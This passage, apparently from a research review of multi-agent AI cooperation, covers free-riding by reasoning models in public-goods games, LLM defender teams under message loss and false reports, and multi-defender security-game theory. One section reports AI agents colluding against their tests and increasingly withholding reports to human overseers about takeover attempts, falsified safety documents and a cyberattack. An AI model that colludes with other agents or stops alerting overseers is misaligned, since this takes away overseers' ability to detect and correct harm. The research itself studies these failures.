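| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same with extended thinking) | 99 | 93 |

Models such as GPT-4o and o1 may differ in more than reasoning, so Li and Shirado also asked GPT-4o to reason in steps. With 15 steps, it contributed in 33% of trials. This test isolates the effect of reasoning better, but the steps may also have suggested a goal. In one five-step example, the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". The small drop for Claude suggests that reasoning does not always lead to free-riding.

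Li and Shirado then had GPT-4o and o1 play ten rounds together. All-GPT-4o groups earned more than five times as much as all-o1 groups. In mixed groups, however, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions, and GPT-4o gradually contributed less. In groups with two of each model, cooperation started at about 58% and fell below 50%.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave agents a way to fight free-riding. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, and each agent chose in every round between a group with rewards and punishments and a group without them. An agent started each round with 20 tokens, and the group multiplied contributions by 1.6 before sharing them. In the group with sanctions, an agent could pay 1 token to give another agent 1 or to take 3 away. The table counts an agent as a free-rider in any round in which it gave 5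 tokens or fewer, and the figures for people come from an earlier experiment on which the game was modelled:

| Players | Average contribution | Free-riders | Punishments per reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People | 18.3 | Near 0% by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 |
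| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 |

The reasoning models again gave less, but more reasoning did not always reduce contributions. The average contribution of o3-mini rose from 9.3 tokens at its low reasoning setting to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. This is weak evidence, because the high setting, like o1-preview, had only one run, and agents free-rode 30% of the time in the high-setting run. Still, it suggests that how a model learned to reason may matter more than how long it reasons. The type of game matters too, as DeepSeek-V3 gave 72% of its tokens here but had contributed in only 23 of 100 one-off games.

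The models used rewards much more than punishments, whereas people did the opposite. A reward moves a token from one member to another and leaves the group's total unchanged, while a punishment takes a total of 4 tokens from the two members involved. But a free-rider who misses out on a small reward may still come out ahead. Models that enforce norms may also do so less when they reason. In a separate game in which one player took points from another, Li and Shirado found that GPT-4o paid to punish the taker in 98 of 100 trials, while the reasoning model o1 did so in 59. Results for other developers' models were mixed.

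Enforcement also works poorly if free-riders can avoid it. GPT-4o chose the group with sanctions 98% of the time and o1-mini only 28%. o1-mini explained that it gave nothing in the group without sanctions because nothing there enforced cooperation. Avalon-M1-Mini could not avoid punishment, which was part of the rules, and it contributed at least 94% despite reasoning at length. These results fit the idea that agents that calculate their own advantage can still cooperate when the rules make cooperation benefit them. However, a team that uses punishment to raise its effort against an equally disciplined rival may only waste more effort.

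The gap between the two kinds of model may be limited to models from 2024 and early 2025, since the newer models in *CoopEval* defected with or without reasoning.

### Fewer reports to humans

A team can work well together and still withhold information from its overseers. Zarov and colleagues tested this in three scenarios modelled on an incident in July 2026. Mother Jones reported that about 1,200 OpenAI agents in that incident cooperated against their tests, and that some gave up their own runs for the group.

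The scenarios gave agents a chance to take control from a human committee, asked engineers to sign a false safety report, or put agents under pressure from others to join a cyberattack. The agents almost always refused. They became less likely to tell anyone outside the team:

| Scenario | Agents that refused | Reported at step 50 | Lowest level | Reported at step 200 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Taking control | All | 100% of runs | 7% or less | 7% or less |
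| False safety report | At least 99% | 68% of engineers | 36–38% | 53% of engineers |
| Cyberattack | All | 77% of runs | 0% | 0% of runs |

Reporting of the false safety document recovered to 68% at step 190 before it dropped again, and the difference between the first and last tests could be due to chance. Reporting never recovered in the other two scenarios. In the last three tests of the cyberattack scenario, a different version of the model played the agents applying the pressure, but reports had almost disappeared before then.

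The agents still noticed the problem. Up to step 180, agents in at least 97% of the cyberattack runs considered in their reasoning whether to alert the humans, even when none of them did. This share fell to 90% at steps 186–190 and to 70% at step 200. People in groups often fail to report trouble because each expects someone else to do it, and the same may be true of these agents. That alone cannot explain the decline in reporting, since the same kind of team reported regularly at step 50.

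Zarov and colleagues suspect that the agents focused on their own team because training never rewarded contacting outsiders. Training did reward communication that helped the team finish its task, and reviews between teammates became more common as reports to humans became rarer. Messaging a regulator takes time before the deadline and adds nothing to the score. This remains a hypothesis, and because the study lacks a single-agent comparison, it is unclear whether the team reward caused the change.

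They plan to reward outside reporting in future training. The reward would have to depend on whether the concern was real, because agents rewarded for every report could learn to raise false alarms.

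## Language-model defenders against intruders: commander, auction or no coordination

Avalon-M1-Mini's agents learned to divide work through long training, without opponents trying to stop them. Ullah and colleagues gave language models with no such training a few seconds to divide up the guarding of a region while other language models attacked it. Intruders got through in 15% of episodes when the defenders settled their conflicts by auction, 32% when one defender commanded the rest, and 29% when each chose alone. A commander running on a stronger model did much better, so the gap between commander and auction was partly due to the cheap model used in the main experiment.

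### Four defenders and three ways to assign them

The game takes place on a flat square that can be read as 1 km across. Four defenders start around a region near one corner, and two or four intruders start about 900 m away. If any intruder enters the region within 40 seconds, the defenders lose. A defender that touches an intruder destroys it but is also out of the game, so destroying four intruders takes all four defenders. Each defender sees only a 60-degree wedge reaching 350 m and learns about other intruders from its teammates' messages.

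Once per second, each defender gets a task: pursue an intruder, hold one of four stations or scout one of 16 areas. Ordinary control software turns the task into movement. The intruders attack or evade, and they share everything they see over a perfect connection. In the main experiment, every agent on both sides ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheap model.

In the commander team, one defender's model picks a task for each defender and sends the orders over the network. In the auction team, each defender scores its possible tasks and an auction assigns them. The independent team uses the same scores without the auction, so each defender takes the task it scores highest.

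These scores, or bids, come mostly from a formula that subtracts a task's drawbacks from its value. In one recorded case, a defender at a station learned of an approaching intruder. Pursuing it had a value of 1.98, with 1.20 for any known intruder and 0.78 for this one's urgency. The formula subtracted 0.40 for travel, 0.15 for leaving the station, 0.12 for the risk of losing the defender and 0.05 for switching tasks, which left a bid of 1.26, compared with 0.34 for staying put. The defender's model can adjust the bids by choosing one of four sets of weights, giving each intruder a low, medium or high priority, and naming up to three preferred tasks, which each gain 0.2. Because pursuing any known intruder has such a high value, several defenders often rank the same pursuit first.

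Ullah and colleagues ran each team from the same 30 starting positions, with either two or four intruders under each of five network conditions, for 900 episodes in total. All the defenders shared a goal and had nothing to gain individually, so the experiment tests allocation and trust but not motive. Every episode had intruders, so the experiment can't show whether an enemy makes a team more cohesive.

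### The auction, step by step

The auction follows an algorithm that Choi, Brunet and How developed for fleets of autonomous vehicles (*Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*, 2009). It needs no auctioneer. Each defender records the highest bid it knows of for each task and who made it, and repeatedly exchanges these records with its teammates.

Suppose that defender A values intruders 1 and 2 at 9 and 7, and defender B values them at 8 and 3. Acting alone, both would chase intruder 1. The auction goes as follows:

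1. A bids 9 for intruder 1, and B bids 8 for it.
2. They exchange tables, and both record A as the winner because 9 beats 8.
3. B looks for another task on which it can beat the recorded bid. Nobody has bid for intruder 2, so B bids 3.
4. They exchange tables again. A already has the task it prefers, so nothing changes and the auction ends.

The total value is 9 + 3 = 12. A perfect commander would send A after intruder 2 and B after intruder 1, for a total of 7 + 8 = 15. The auction does not produce this assignment because A has no reason to consider B's alternatives. If they switched, A would lose 2 and B would gain 5.

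Choi and colleagues proved that, under reasonable assumptions about the scores, the algorithm always ends with no two members on the same task. Brunet (2008) showed in *Consensus-based auctions for decentralized task assignment* that the version with one task per member always achieves at least half of the best possible total. The total can be close to half. For example, if A valued the intruders at 10 and 9, and B valued them at 9 and 0, the auction would achieve 10 out of a possible 18.

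A team without a commander could also reach the best total. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (Lott and Honary, 2026) compared six methods for dividing up places to visit among four simulated robots, without language models or opponents. In one method, each robot works out the best assignment for the whole team, and robots with the same information reach the same answer. A and B would then both see that they should swap. Robots using this method also sent the fewest messages when the network was unreliable. Ullah and colleagues did not test this method.

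The auction also relies on defenders bidding honestly. A defender gives up nothing by winning a task, so one with its own targets to protect could exaggerate its bid for whichever intruder threatened those targets.

### How often intruders got through

These are the breach rates, meaning the share of episodes in which an intruder entered the region. They leave out the condition with false reports:

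| Team | Two intruders | Four intruders | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Commander | 10% | 53% | 32% |
| Auction | 7% | 23% | 15% |
| Independent | 3% | 54% | 29% |

Overall, the commander team's breach rate was 17 percentage points higher than the auction team's (95% confidence interval 9 to 24), and the independent team's was 14 points higher (6 to 22). There was no clear difference between the commander and independent teams. Almost all of the auction's advantage came from episodes with four intruders, where it was about 30 points. With two intruders, the independent team had the fewest breaches, though its difference from the auction team could be due to chance. Two defenders chasing the same intruder do less harm in these episodes because two other defenders are free to stop the second intruder.

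The breach counts understate the danger because episodes stop after 40 seconds. Across all five network conditions, 254 four-intruder episodes had no breach, but 126 of them ended with an intruder still alive, and most of these intruders were still approaching. Even if all 126 had ended in a breach, the auction team would have had the fewest episodes with a breach, at 83 of 150, compared with 115 for the commander team and 124 for the independent team.

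On a faultless network, the auction team never had two defenders on the same task in 2,035 checks, while the independent team had the 68% duplication rate mentioned earlier. The independent team's duplication left gaps elsewhere. Across the four network conditions in the table, the independent team left known intruders without a pursuer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for the auction team.

The commander team rarely duplicated tasks either, and it left known intruders without a pursuer only 14% of the time. But it hardly looked for new intruders. The commander's model chose scouting for 16 of 39,077 tasks and otherwise mostly kept defenders at their stations until an intruder appeared. Intruders went unseen 59% of the time, compared with 41% against the auction team.

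The auction and independent teams differ only in the auction, so the auction very likely caused the gap between them. The comparison with the commander is less clear, because the auction team also got more help from the researchers' formula, which sent defenders out to scout, whereas the commander's model had to choose scouting itself. Ullah and colleagues did not include a program that assigned tasks centrally using the same bids, which would have separated the effect of central control from the effect of the model's poor judgement.

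Removing the commander also doesn't improve coordination by itself. Ullah and colleagues describe an earlier comparison of four ways for language models to coordinate robots that faced no opponents. Mixed designs did best, followed by a central planner, and robots that settled their plans through rounds of debate did worst. In the auction team, the models never discuss who should do what, because ordinary software assigns the tasks.

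### Lost messages and short radio range

Each figure in this table covers 60 episodes, half with two intruders and half with four:

| Network condition | Commander | Auction | Independent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Faultless | 25% | 15% | 23% |
| Random message loss | 23% | 17% | 25% |
| Message loss in bursts | 35% | 15% | 32% |
| Short radio range | 43% | 13% | 35% |
| One defender sends false reports | 37% | 20% | 27% |

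Randomly losing 30% of the exchanges between defenders had almost no effect, probably because the defenders repeated their information ten times a second. When the same average share was lost in bursts, the commander team's breach rate rose by 10 percentage points, with an interval from −6 to 26. The bursts lasted only about a third of a second on average, so the increase may well be due to chance.

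The results were clearer when radio range was short, so that defenders could reach only teammates within 150 m and had to relay messages to the others. Only 61% of the commander's orders that would have changed a defender's task arrived, and the breach rate for the commander's team rose by 18 points (1 to 36). In one recorded episode, orders to pursue an intruder never arrived, and that intruder later entered the region.

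The auction team's breach rate fell by 2 points, a change that could be due to chance, even though its network was more fragmented. All of its active defenders were connected, directly or through relays, in 14% of communication rounds, compared with 61% for the commander team. A cut-off defender in the auction team can still act on its own bids, whereas one in the commander team keeps following its last order.

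The auction itself worked less well under these conditions. Two or more defenders had the same task in 27% of checks, and known intruders had no pursuer 29% of the time, up from 8–9% when messages were only getting lost. It is unclear why this did not lead to more breaches, and 60 episodes may be too few to reveal a moderate increase. The simulation also made isolation easier to cope with than it would be for a real team, because every defender always knew exactly where its teammates were, even when it could not contact them.

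### False reports from a compromised defender

In the last condition, one defender misreported an intruder's position by 100 m, generally making the intruder seem farther from the region. Teammates kept the newest report and did not check it against others.

The breach rate rose by 12 points for the commander team (−4 to 27), 5 for the auction team (−6 to 16) and 3 for the independent team (−14 to 21). Ullah and colleagues conclude that false reports hurt the commander most, but the evidence is weak. The commander accepted at least one false report in 55 of 60 episodes, and the auction team's defenders in 50. The intruder with the false position caused only 7 of the commander team's 22 breaches, so the other 15 were at most an indirect result of the false reports. An earlier study of text tasks, which Ullah and colleagues cite, found that a hierarchy was the structure most resistant to faulty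 agents.

The attack also did not target the weakest point of each design. The compromised defender was never the commander, which could have sent false orders to the whole team. It also never submitted false bids in the auction, where it could have inflated a bid to win an intruder and then ignored that intruder while the auction kept its teammates on other tasks.

Agents can guard against faulty reports by checking each one before using it. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) tested this on mathematics and common-sense questions in networks of seven or nine agents. Each agent scored its neighbours' answers and filtered out the poor ones, which kept accuracy up when faulty members made it collapse under other methods. But the method needs agents that can recognise a good answer, and an overconfident agent may reject neighbours' correct answers. A defender that cannot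 see an intruder may be unable to judge a teammate's report of its position unless a second teammate has also seen it.

Agents must also act on what they detect. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026) describes a stag hunt that succeeded only if every agent joined in. When one agent promised to join and then defected, the others noticed within one round, yet about half kept hunting the stag even though the hunt could not succeed without the defector.

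### Weak and strong models in charge

In the main experiment, the auction team's models had little control over their bids and could not rule out a known intruder. Ullah and colleagues also tested a version in which each model set all 12 weights in the formula and could multiply the value of pursuing any intruder by 0 to 2. With the cheap model, the breach rate rose from 15% to 53%, an increase of 38 points (30 to 45). With four intruders, it rose from 23% to 77%. They added this comparison after seeing some results, but the effect is too large to dismiss for that reason.

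The auction worked as before, so it could not correct bad bids. Once a defender knew of an intruder, the cheap model typically raised the value of chasing any intruder and lowered the weights on scouting and watching open ground. Intruders then went unseen 53% of the time instead of 41%.

GPT-6.1 Sol, a stronger model, handled the same authority better. Before it knew of any intruder, it put most of the weight on watching and scouting. Once it knew of one, it gave less weight to chasing intruders in general and more to chasing those that were urgent and catchable. On a faultless network with four intruders, its team suffered 7 breaches in 30 episodes, compared with 23 for the cheap model with the same authority. The cheap model also suffered only 7 when it could make just small adjustments to the formula, so the stronger model with more authority did no better than that.

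A stronger model helped the commander more. These are the numbers of breaches in 60 episodes:

| Team | Faultless network | False reports |
|---|---:|---:|
| Commander, cheap model | 15 | 22 |
| Commander, GPT-6.1 Sol | 8 | 4 |
| Auction, cheap model, little authority | 9 | 12 |

The improvement under false reports was 30 points (18 to 42). The stronger commander still accepted false reports in 41 episodes, but a defender pursued an intruder based on a false position in only 14, compared with 30 for the weaker commander. With GPT-6.1 Sol in both designs, four intruders and a faultless network, the commander team suffered 8 breaches in 30 episodes and the auction team 7. A good commander can therefore match the auction when its orders arrive. Ullah and colleagues did not test the stronger commander with short radio range, where better judgement would not have helped orders reach defenders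 that were out of contact.

Delays could also be a problem outside the simulation, which paused for every model call. GPT-6.1 Sol took a median of 5.7 seconds per command, compared with 2.0 for the cheap model, and an intruder can fly more than 100 m in that time. An auction team would also have to wait for its models, but its defenders could keep bidding with the default formula in the meantime.

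Opponents can also exploit a model's judgement. In a smaller test with five starting positions, birds and civilian drones shared the airspace, and the models received an image of each object. When the images showed the intruders as drones built from stuffed birds, GPT-6.1 Sol ignored them in about 60% of its decisions. Adding a one-sentence warning about such disguises cut this to 25% for the commander and 0% for the auction team. The cheap model still often gave the disguised intruders low priority or no pursuer. The warning named the exact trick, which a real defender might not know in advance.

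### Why identical agents collide

Probability partly explains the independent team's duplication. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) considered agents that choose at the same time, without communicating, and with the same probability of picking each target. Such agents can guarantee that they all choose the same target, but not that they choose different ones. Two agents with two targets choose different ones at most half the time, and four agents with four targets all choose different ones at most 3/4 × 1/2 × 1/4 of the time, or about 9%.

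Giving two copies of a model different labels does not stop them from making the same choice unless they share a rule for using the labels. In a game that Yuan and colleagues built, two copies had to collect eight balls in ten steps, and neither got the ball if both reached for the same one. With randomness in the model's output turned off, the copies never finished, even when one was labeled "Leader" and the other "Follower". After each collision, both revised their choices in the same way and collided again.

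Asking each agent to predict its teammate's choice helped, but the predictions were right only about 30% of the time when the agents had to split up, compared with over 90% when they had to choose the same target. Yuan and colleagues then had each agent work out from the scene whether a target needed one agent or all of them, and use its own label to decide which share of the work to take. Across all their versions of the game, this raised the success rate from 71.1% with prediction to 99.6%. So agents can divide work without sending messages if they differ in some visible way and derive the same rule for using that difference.

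*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found the same contrast between matching and splitting. The researchers told 13 models that the other players were copies of themselves and had them play each game once without communicating. A score of 0 means the copies did as well as in a standard equilibrium without coordination, 1 is the best possible joint result, and −1 is the worst. In two-player games that rewarded matching choices, most models scored above 0. In games that rewarded different choices, several small open models scored below −0.5.

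GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 even when the players had to choose differently. Two copies would be very unlikely to score that high if they chose with the same probabilities. The copies may have based their choices on the only difference between them, their labels as Player 1 and Player 2.

Playing in teams was harder. Sinishaw and colleagues had 11 open models play as two teams of two or three copies each. With three possible actions, most models scored below 0 in nearly every game, and the two best scored clearly above 0 only when each team needed a certain number of members to choose a particular action. A model with several partners has to guess how they will divide among the options, rather than anticipate a single choice. GPT-5.6 Luna and the other commercial model did not play the team games because of the cost, so the study shows little about how current leading models would do.

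The defenders in the perimeter game differ in where they start and what they see. The auction uses these differences to divide tasks among them, and if two bids are equal, the lower-numbered defender wins.

### A team that rarely struck together

In *MARL-BattleGrounds*, Hawili, Altmann and colleagues (2026) tested a language-model team against stronger opponents. In their game, two teams of five characters fight in an arena with obstacles. Each character has different abilities, such as healing teammates or slowing enemies. Five copies of the small model Qwen3.5-9B played as one team, and each copy's prompt contained only the rules, its own view and its legal moves. They faced six teams trained on the game by reinforcement learning and three scripted programs.

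The language-model team lost 77 of its 90 games and drew the other 13, although 99.97% of its moves were legal. These are averages per game:

| Measure | Language-model team | Opponents |
|---|---:|---:|
| Uses of the basic ability (an attack or a heal) | 31 | 271 |
| Turns in which two or more members dealt damage | 1.1 | 45.7 |
| Kills shared between members | 0 | 8.5 |
| Distance between members, in map units | 6.8 | 2.9 |

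Hawili and colleagues conclude that the agents followed the rules without forming a team. The figures on joint attacks are weaker evidence than they look, because the agents rarely attacked. If members attack at random times, chance overlaps grow with roughly the square of the number of attacks. The opponents used their basic abilities about nine times as often as the agents did, and that difference alone could explain the whole gap in joint attacks. The model could not remember earlier turns or reason before answering, so a larger model that could do both might play very differently.

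Attacking together did not distinguish stronger opponents from weaker ones either. Stronger teams stayed closer together, so that protective abilities covered more members, and their healers more often chose someone who was hurt. Training had given the best team something like norms, but they worked only among agents that had learned them together. When Hawili and colleagues replaced one member of that team with an agent trained by another method, the team did worse with 24 of 25 such newcomers, by 0.8 to 7.2 points per game. The other four members did not adjust their positions to the newcomer.

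A human expert who controlled all five characters beat the best trained team in all three games. Under the expert, 89% of uses of the characters' most powerful abilities came within four turns of a teammate's, compared with about 60% expected from random timing. The trained team managed 57%, no better than chance, because its five agents each decided separately when to act. The expert had helped design the game, could think for as long as necessary before each move, and knew that every order would reach the characters. A commander should do best under these conditions.

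## Defenders who each protect their own targets

The defenders in the perimeter game all lost if an intruder entered their region. Companies that run parts of one power grid, or countries that patrol the same sea, also face a common attacker, but each cares mainly about its own losses. Game theory predicts that such defenders often spend too much on protection, because each gains when the attacker picks another defender's target.

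### A race to avoid being the weakest target

In a security game, a defender first commits to a level of protection for each target, such as the share of days on which a patrol visits it. The attacker learns these levels by watching, but doesn't know where the patrol will be on a given day. It then attacks the target where it expects to gain most. Software based on such games has scheduled dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport and boat patrols for the US Coast Guard. That software assumes one defender is in charge of all the targets. *Multidefender Security Games* (Lou, Smith and Vorobeychik, 2015) instead gives each defender its own targets.

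In their simplest version, each of n defenders has one target. Suppose that the target is worth 10 to its owner, that full protection costs 6, and that protection with a probability q of stopping an attack costs 6q. The attacker hits the least protected target and chooses at random if several tie. If all the defenders choose the same q, each expects to pay

6q + 10(1 − q)/n.

If a defender raises its protection by a small amount δ, it is no longer among the weakest, and its total loss becomes 6(q + δ). This is lower than before by 10(1 − q)/n − 6δ, which is positive for a small enough δ whenever q is below 1.

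For example, if five defenders each have 50% protection, each spends 3 on it and expects to lose 1. If one of them moves to 51%, it spends another 0.06 and no longer expects to lose anything. The other four now expect to lose 1.25 each, so they have even more reason to raise their own protection. A defender far above the rest saves money by dropping to just above the lowest level, so the levels stay close together as they rise.

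The race ends when all five defenders fully protect their targets, spending 6 each and 30 in total. A defender that then lowered its protection to q would certainly be attacked, and its expected cost would be 6q + 10(1 − q), which is more than 6. If the team planned jointly and protected every target equally, its total expected cost would be 30q + 10(1 − q), or 10 + 20q. This is lowest when q is 0, so the team would leave every target open and accept the loss of one, at a cost of 10.

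When a team competes for one prize, its members put in too little effort because each ignores how its effort benefits the others. Defenders who each protect their own targets also ignore their effect on each other, but that effect is harmful because a little more protection of one target sends the attacker to a neighbour.

The joint plan is better than full protection only because the attacker strikes once. If the attacker could hit all five open targets, the team would lose 50, and spending 30 on full protection would be better for everyone. The example therefore fits a single crew of thieves better than malicious software that copies itself.

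### The cost of acting separately

Lou and colleagues measure the waste by dividing the total cost when defenders act separately by the cost of the best joint plan, a ratio called the price of anarchy. The last column of this table adds a cost of 1 for each target, which its owner bears whatever happens:

| Defenders | Cost when separate | Cost of joint plan | Ratio | Ratio with the extra cost |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
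| 2 | 12 | 10 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 30 | 10 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 60 | 10 | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 600 | 10 | 60.0 | 6.4 |

Without the extra cost, the ratio grows in proportion to the number of defenders, but with it the ratio never exceeds 7. This difference, which Lou and colleagues find surprising and significant, comes from how the ratio is calculated. The extra cost grows with the number of defenders under both plans, which lowers the ratio but leaves the wasted money unchanged, at 590 for a hundred defenders.

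In an equilibrium, no defender can gain by changing only its own protection. The simplest version has an equilibrium only if a target is worth at least as much as its full protection costs. Suppose each target is worth 6 and full protection costs 10. If every defender fully protects its target, any one of them does better by dropping its protection and accepting the loss. The others can then cut their protection to just above zero, and the defenders start raising their protection above one another's again. Lou and colleagues predict that defenders will end up at the level where they have least to gain by changing, which is 60% protection here. Five defenders then bear a total cost of 32.4, compared with 6 under a joint plan.

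If each defender has k targets, an equilibrium exists only if one target is worth at least k times the cost of protecting it. The attacker looks for the weakest target, so a defender has to protect all k targets to prevent a single loss.

A patrol that visits one target may have to pass others on the way. *Multi-defender Security Games with Schedules* (2023) proves that a game with fixed patrol routes can have no equilibrium. An equilibrium does exist if each patrol is allowed to skip any of the stops on its route.

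Targets can also depend on each other, as when a failure at one power station spreads to the next. Lou and colleagues simulated networks of 64 targets divided among different numbers of defenders. With weak links, where a failure spread to each neighbour with a probability of 10–30%, separate defenders tended to over-protect, and they did worst with one target each. With strong links, one defender's protection also helps its neighbours, who can then rely on it instead of protecting their own targets. In these networks, a moderate number of defenders did worst because they protected far too little. The result with 64 defenders was close to the best joint result, probably because their competition to push the attack elsewhere produced about as much protection as the network needed.

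In parts of three real power networks, however, over-protection was the main problem even with fairly strong links, though only when there were many defenders. All the network results come from a computer search for approximate equilibria, so they are less certain than the proofs for unlinked targets.

### Patrols that overlap

In the models so far, each defender can guard only its own targets. In *Stackelberg Security Games with Multiple Uncoordinated Defenders*, Gan, Elkind and Wooldridge (2018) give each defender a fixed number of patrols that can guard any target. One of their examples is the effort to stop oil theft in the waters between Singapore, Indonesia and Malaysia. All the defenders want every target to be safe, but they value the targets differently. Since the attacker will strike somewhere, each defender would prefer the attack to hit a target it values less.

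An exact equilibrium may not exist in this game. *Robust Solutions for Multi-Defender Stackelberg Security Games* (Mutzari, Aumann and Kraus, 2022) shows why with an example of a single defender that has enough patrols to guard two targets all the time. The defender gets 3 if an attack on the first target fails and 2 if it succeeds. For the second target, it gets 1 or 0. If the defender always guards the second target but guards the first only 99% of the time, the attacker chooses the first and the defender earns 2.99 on average. At 99.9%, it earns 2.999. At 100%, the attacker has no reason to prefer either target and may choose the second, which leaves the defender with 1. The defender has no best choice because it earns more as it gets closer to 100%, but can do much worse at 100% itself.

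Even deciding whether a given game has an exact equilibrium is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every large case. But Gan and colleagues proved that approximate equilibria always exist, in which no defender can gain more than some tiny amount by changing its patrols, and they found an efficient way to calculate them. In the simplest case, where the defenders' preferences between targets do not depend on how well protected the targets are, it works as follows:

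1. Choose a level of temptation that every guarded target should offer the attacker.
2. Let the defenders take turns. Each guards the targets it values most first, until they reach the chosen level or its patrols run out.
3. If the patrols run out too soon, choose a more tempting level. If some are left over, choose a less tempting one.
4. Once the patrols are just enough, slightly reduce the protection of the last target that received any, so that the attacker goes there.

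A defender cannot draw the attacker to a target the defender cares about less, because it would have to remove its own patrols from that target and it has none there.

The proof assumes that every defender prefers attacks to fail. If a compromised defender wants an attack on some target to succeed, even an approximate equilibrium may not exist.

### What a coordinator can guarantee

Independent patrols also waste effort. *Mechanism Design for Defense Coordination in Security Games* (Gan, Elkind and colleagues, 2020) describes two vessels that each visit the same place half the time. If they choose their days independently, at least one is there 75% of the time and both are there 25% of the time. If they take turns, one of them is always there, for the same effort.

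A coordinator could pool all the patrols and arrange such turns, but defenders with different priorities want different plans. Gan and colleagues list four things a coordinator should achieve:

- No other plan is better for some defenders and worse for none.
- Every defender does at least as well as it would without coordination.
- No defender gains by lying about how much it values each target.
- If the coordinator can only recommend patrols, no defender gains by ignoring its recommendation.

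They prove that no coordinator can always achieve all four. With three or more targets, the second and third already conflict, even if "without coordination" means the worst equilibrium for each defender. The proof uses a theorem about voting, which says that when at least three outcomes can win, the only rule under which no voter can ever gain by lying is to let one voter decide. Here, the outcome is the target that the attacker strikes. The deciding defender would send the attacker to the target it values least, which may be the one another defender values most. That other defender could do better without coordination, by guarding that target full-time.

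If the coordinator knows what the defenders value, it can achieve the first two aims by calculating an equilibrium without coordination, then searching for the joint plan with the highest total benefit that leaves no defender worse off than in that equilibrium. A company that sets the goals of all its AI agents has this knowledge, but agents with different owners could lie about what they value. Even with full knowledge, a coordinator that can only recommend patrols cannot always achieve the first, second and fourth aims together, because efficient plans sometimes require a defender to guard a target that it would rather leave as bait.

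### Repaying chosen losses

A coordinator can also change what defenders want. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Coordinating Followers to Reach Better Equilibria*, give it a budget from which it promises to repay some of a defender's losses at particular targets. A defender's expected loss is then the sum over all its targets of

(loss − repayment) × (chance that no patrol is there) × (chance of an attack).

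If a coordinator promises to repay a defender's losses at one target, that defender has less reason to guard it and can leave it to another defender. Suppose defenders A and B each split one patrol equally between two targets that are equally likely to be attacked. Each target then has a guard 75% of the time. If the coordinator promises to repay everything A loses at the first target, A moves its patrol to the second. B then does best to stay at the first, so both targets always have a guard. No attack succeeds, and the coordinator never has to pay.

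Real cases are harder because there are too many targets to guard and the payments have to fit the budget. Wang and colleagues used a program that calculates an equilibrium, estimates how it would shift if each repayment changed slightly, and adjusts the repayments accordingly. It repeated these steps for 5,000 rounds. They tested this on 100 random games with five defenders, each responsible for 50 targets. Their method protected the targets better than the other optimisation methods they tried, which barely improved on paying nothing. All the methods they compared set repayments, so the comparison does not show whether repayment works better than pooling patrols. The coordinator also has to know each defender's losses, which defenders may have reason to misstate.

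Repayment could also stop the race in the first example. Suppose the five defenders each pay 2 into a fund, which gives 10 to whichever one the attacker hits. Protection no longer saves its owner anything, so nobody buys it, and each defender pays 2 instead of 6. But a defender that leaves the fund and buys 1% protection pays only 0.06, and the attacker turns to the other four, whose payments rise to 2.5. The fund therefore needs a way to stop members from leaving.

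### Plans that survive small errors

In the equilibria that Gan and colleagues calculate, the attacker is almost indifferent between several targets, so a defender's small mistake about the attacker's preferences can lead the attacker to choose an unexpected target. In the example with two targets and one defender, if the second target is slightly more tempting than the defender thought, the defender may get a payoff of 1 instead of nearly 3.

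Mutzari and colleagues assume instead that the attacker usually picks its best target but sometimes picks another. The attacker chooses a target with probability below ε if another target is better for it by more than a margin δ. Their algorithm leaves one target weaker than the rest by more than δ, so small errors hardly change where the attacker is likely to strike. The resulting plan remains an approximate equilibrium in every game that differs only slightly from the one the defenders planned for.

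The guarantee can be loose. In a version of the same example with one patrol, the plan tolerates errors of 0.01 in the payoffs, but the proof shows only that the defender could gain at most 0.665 by changing the plan. This limit is over a fifth of the range from 0 to 3, although the real gain may be much smaller.

### When coalitions hold together

Mutzari, Aumann and Kraus also study which alliances would last. They use the approach from *Coalition Formation in Multi-defender Security Games*, by Mutzari, Gan and Kraus, where any group of defenders can pool its patrols and act as one. An arrangement is stable unless some group of defenders could leave and every member of that group would gain, however the others responded.

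If the defenders left behind can coordinate their retaliation, an approximately stable arrangement always exists. The proof requires that the attacker is close enough to rational and that the defenders do not have so many patrols that an attack is almost certain to fail. It also assumes that defenders will retaliate even when doing so hurts them, so some of the threats that hold a coalition together may not be credible.

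If the defenders left behind must act separately, a stable arrangement may not exist. Mutzari and colleagues prove this with an example that has six targets and four defenders with one patrol each. Defenders 1 and 2 care most about the first three targets, and defenders 3 and 4 care most about the last three. A defender's payoff is between 0 and 1 if one of its important targets is attacked, and between 5 and 6 if the attack is elsewhere.

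If defenders 1 and 2 leave together, they can guard each of their important targets two thirds of the time. Defenders 3 and 4, acting separately, can guard each of theirs only about 62% of the time, so the attacker will probably strike one of those instead. Defenders 1 and 2 can therefore count on a payoff of at least 4 each, and by the same reasoning so can 3 and 4 if they leave. But any attack gives at most 6 to a member of one pair and 1 to a member of the other. That totals 7, and giving all four defenders at least 4 would require 8, so one pair can always gain by leaving. If the two defenders left behind could also pool their patrols, they could match the two-thirds coverage, and leaving would be less attractive.

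### How much the attacker knows

In all these models, the attacker learns the protection levels before choosing a single target. Lou and colleagues, and Gan and colleagues in both their studies, also assume that the attacker always picks the best target for itself, however small that target's advantage over the others. Wang and colleagues, like Mutzari and colleagues, allow the attacker to make mistakes, but it still tends to prefer weaker targets.

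The race to full protection depends heavily on these assumptions. In Wang and colleagues' formula, the chance of an attack on equally attractive targets is proportional to e^(−ωq), where a larger ω means a more discerning attacker. Applied to the first example with five defenders, it gives these results:

| How much likelier an attack is with 10 points less protection | Each defender's protection | Total cost |
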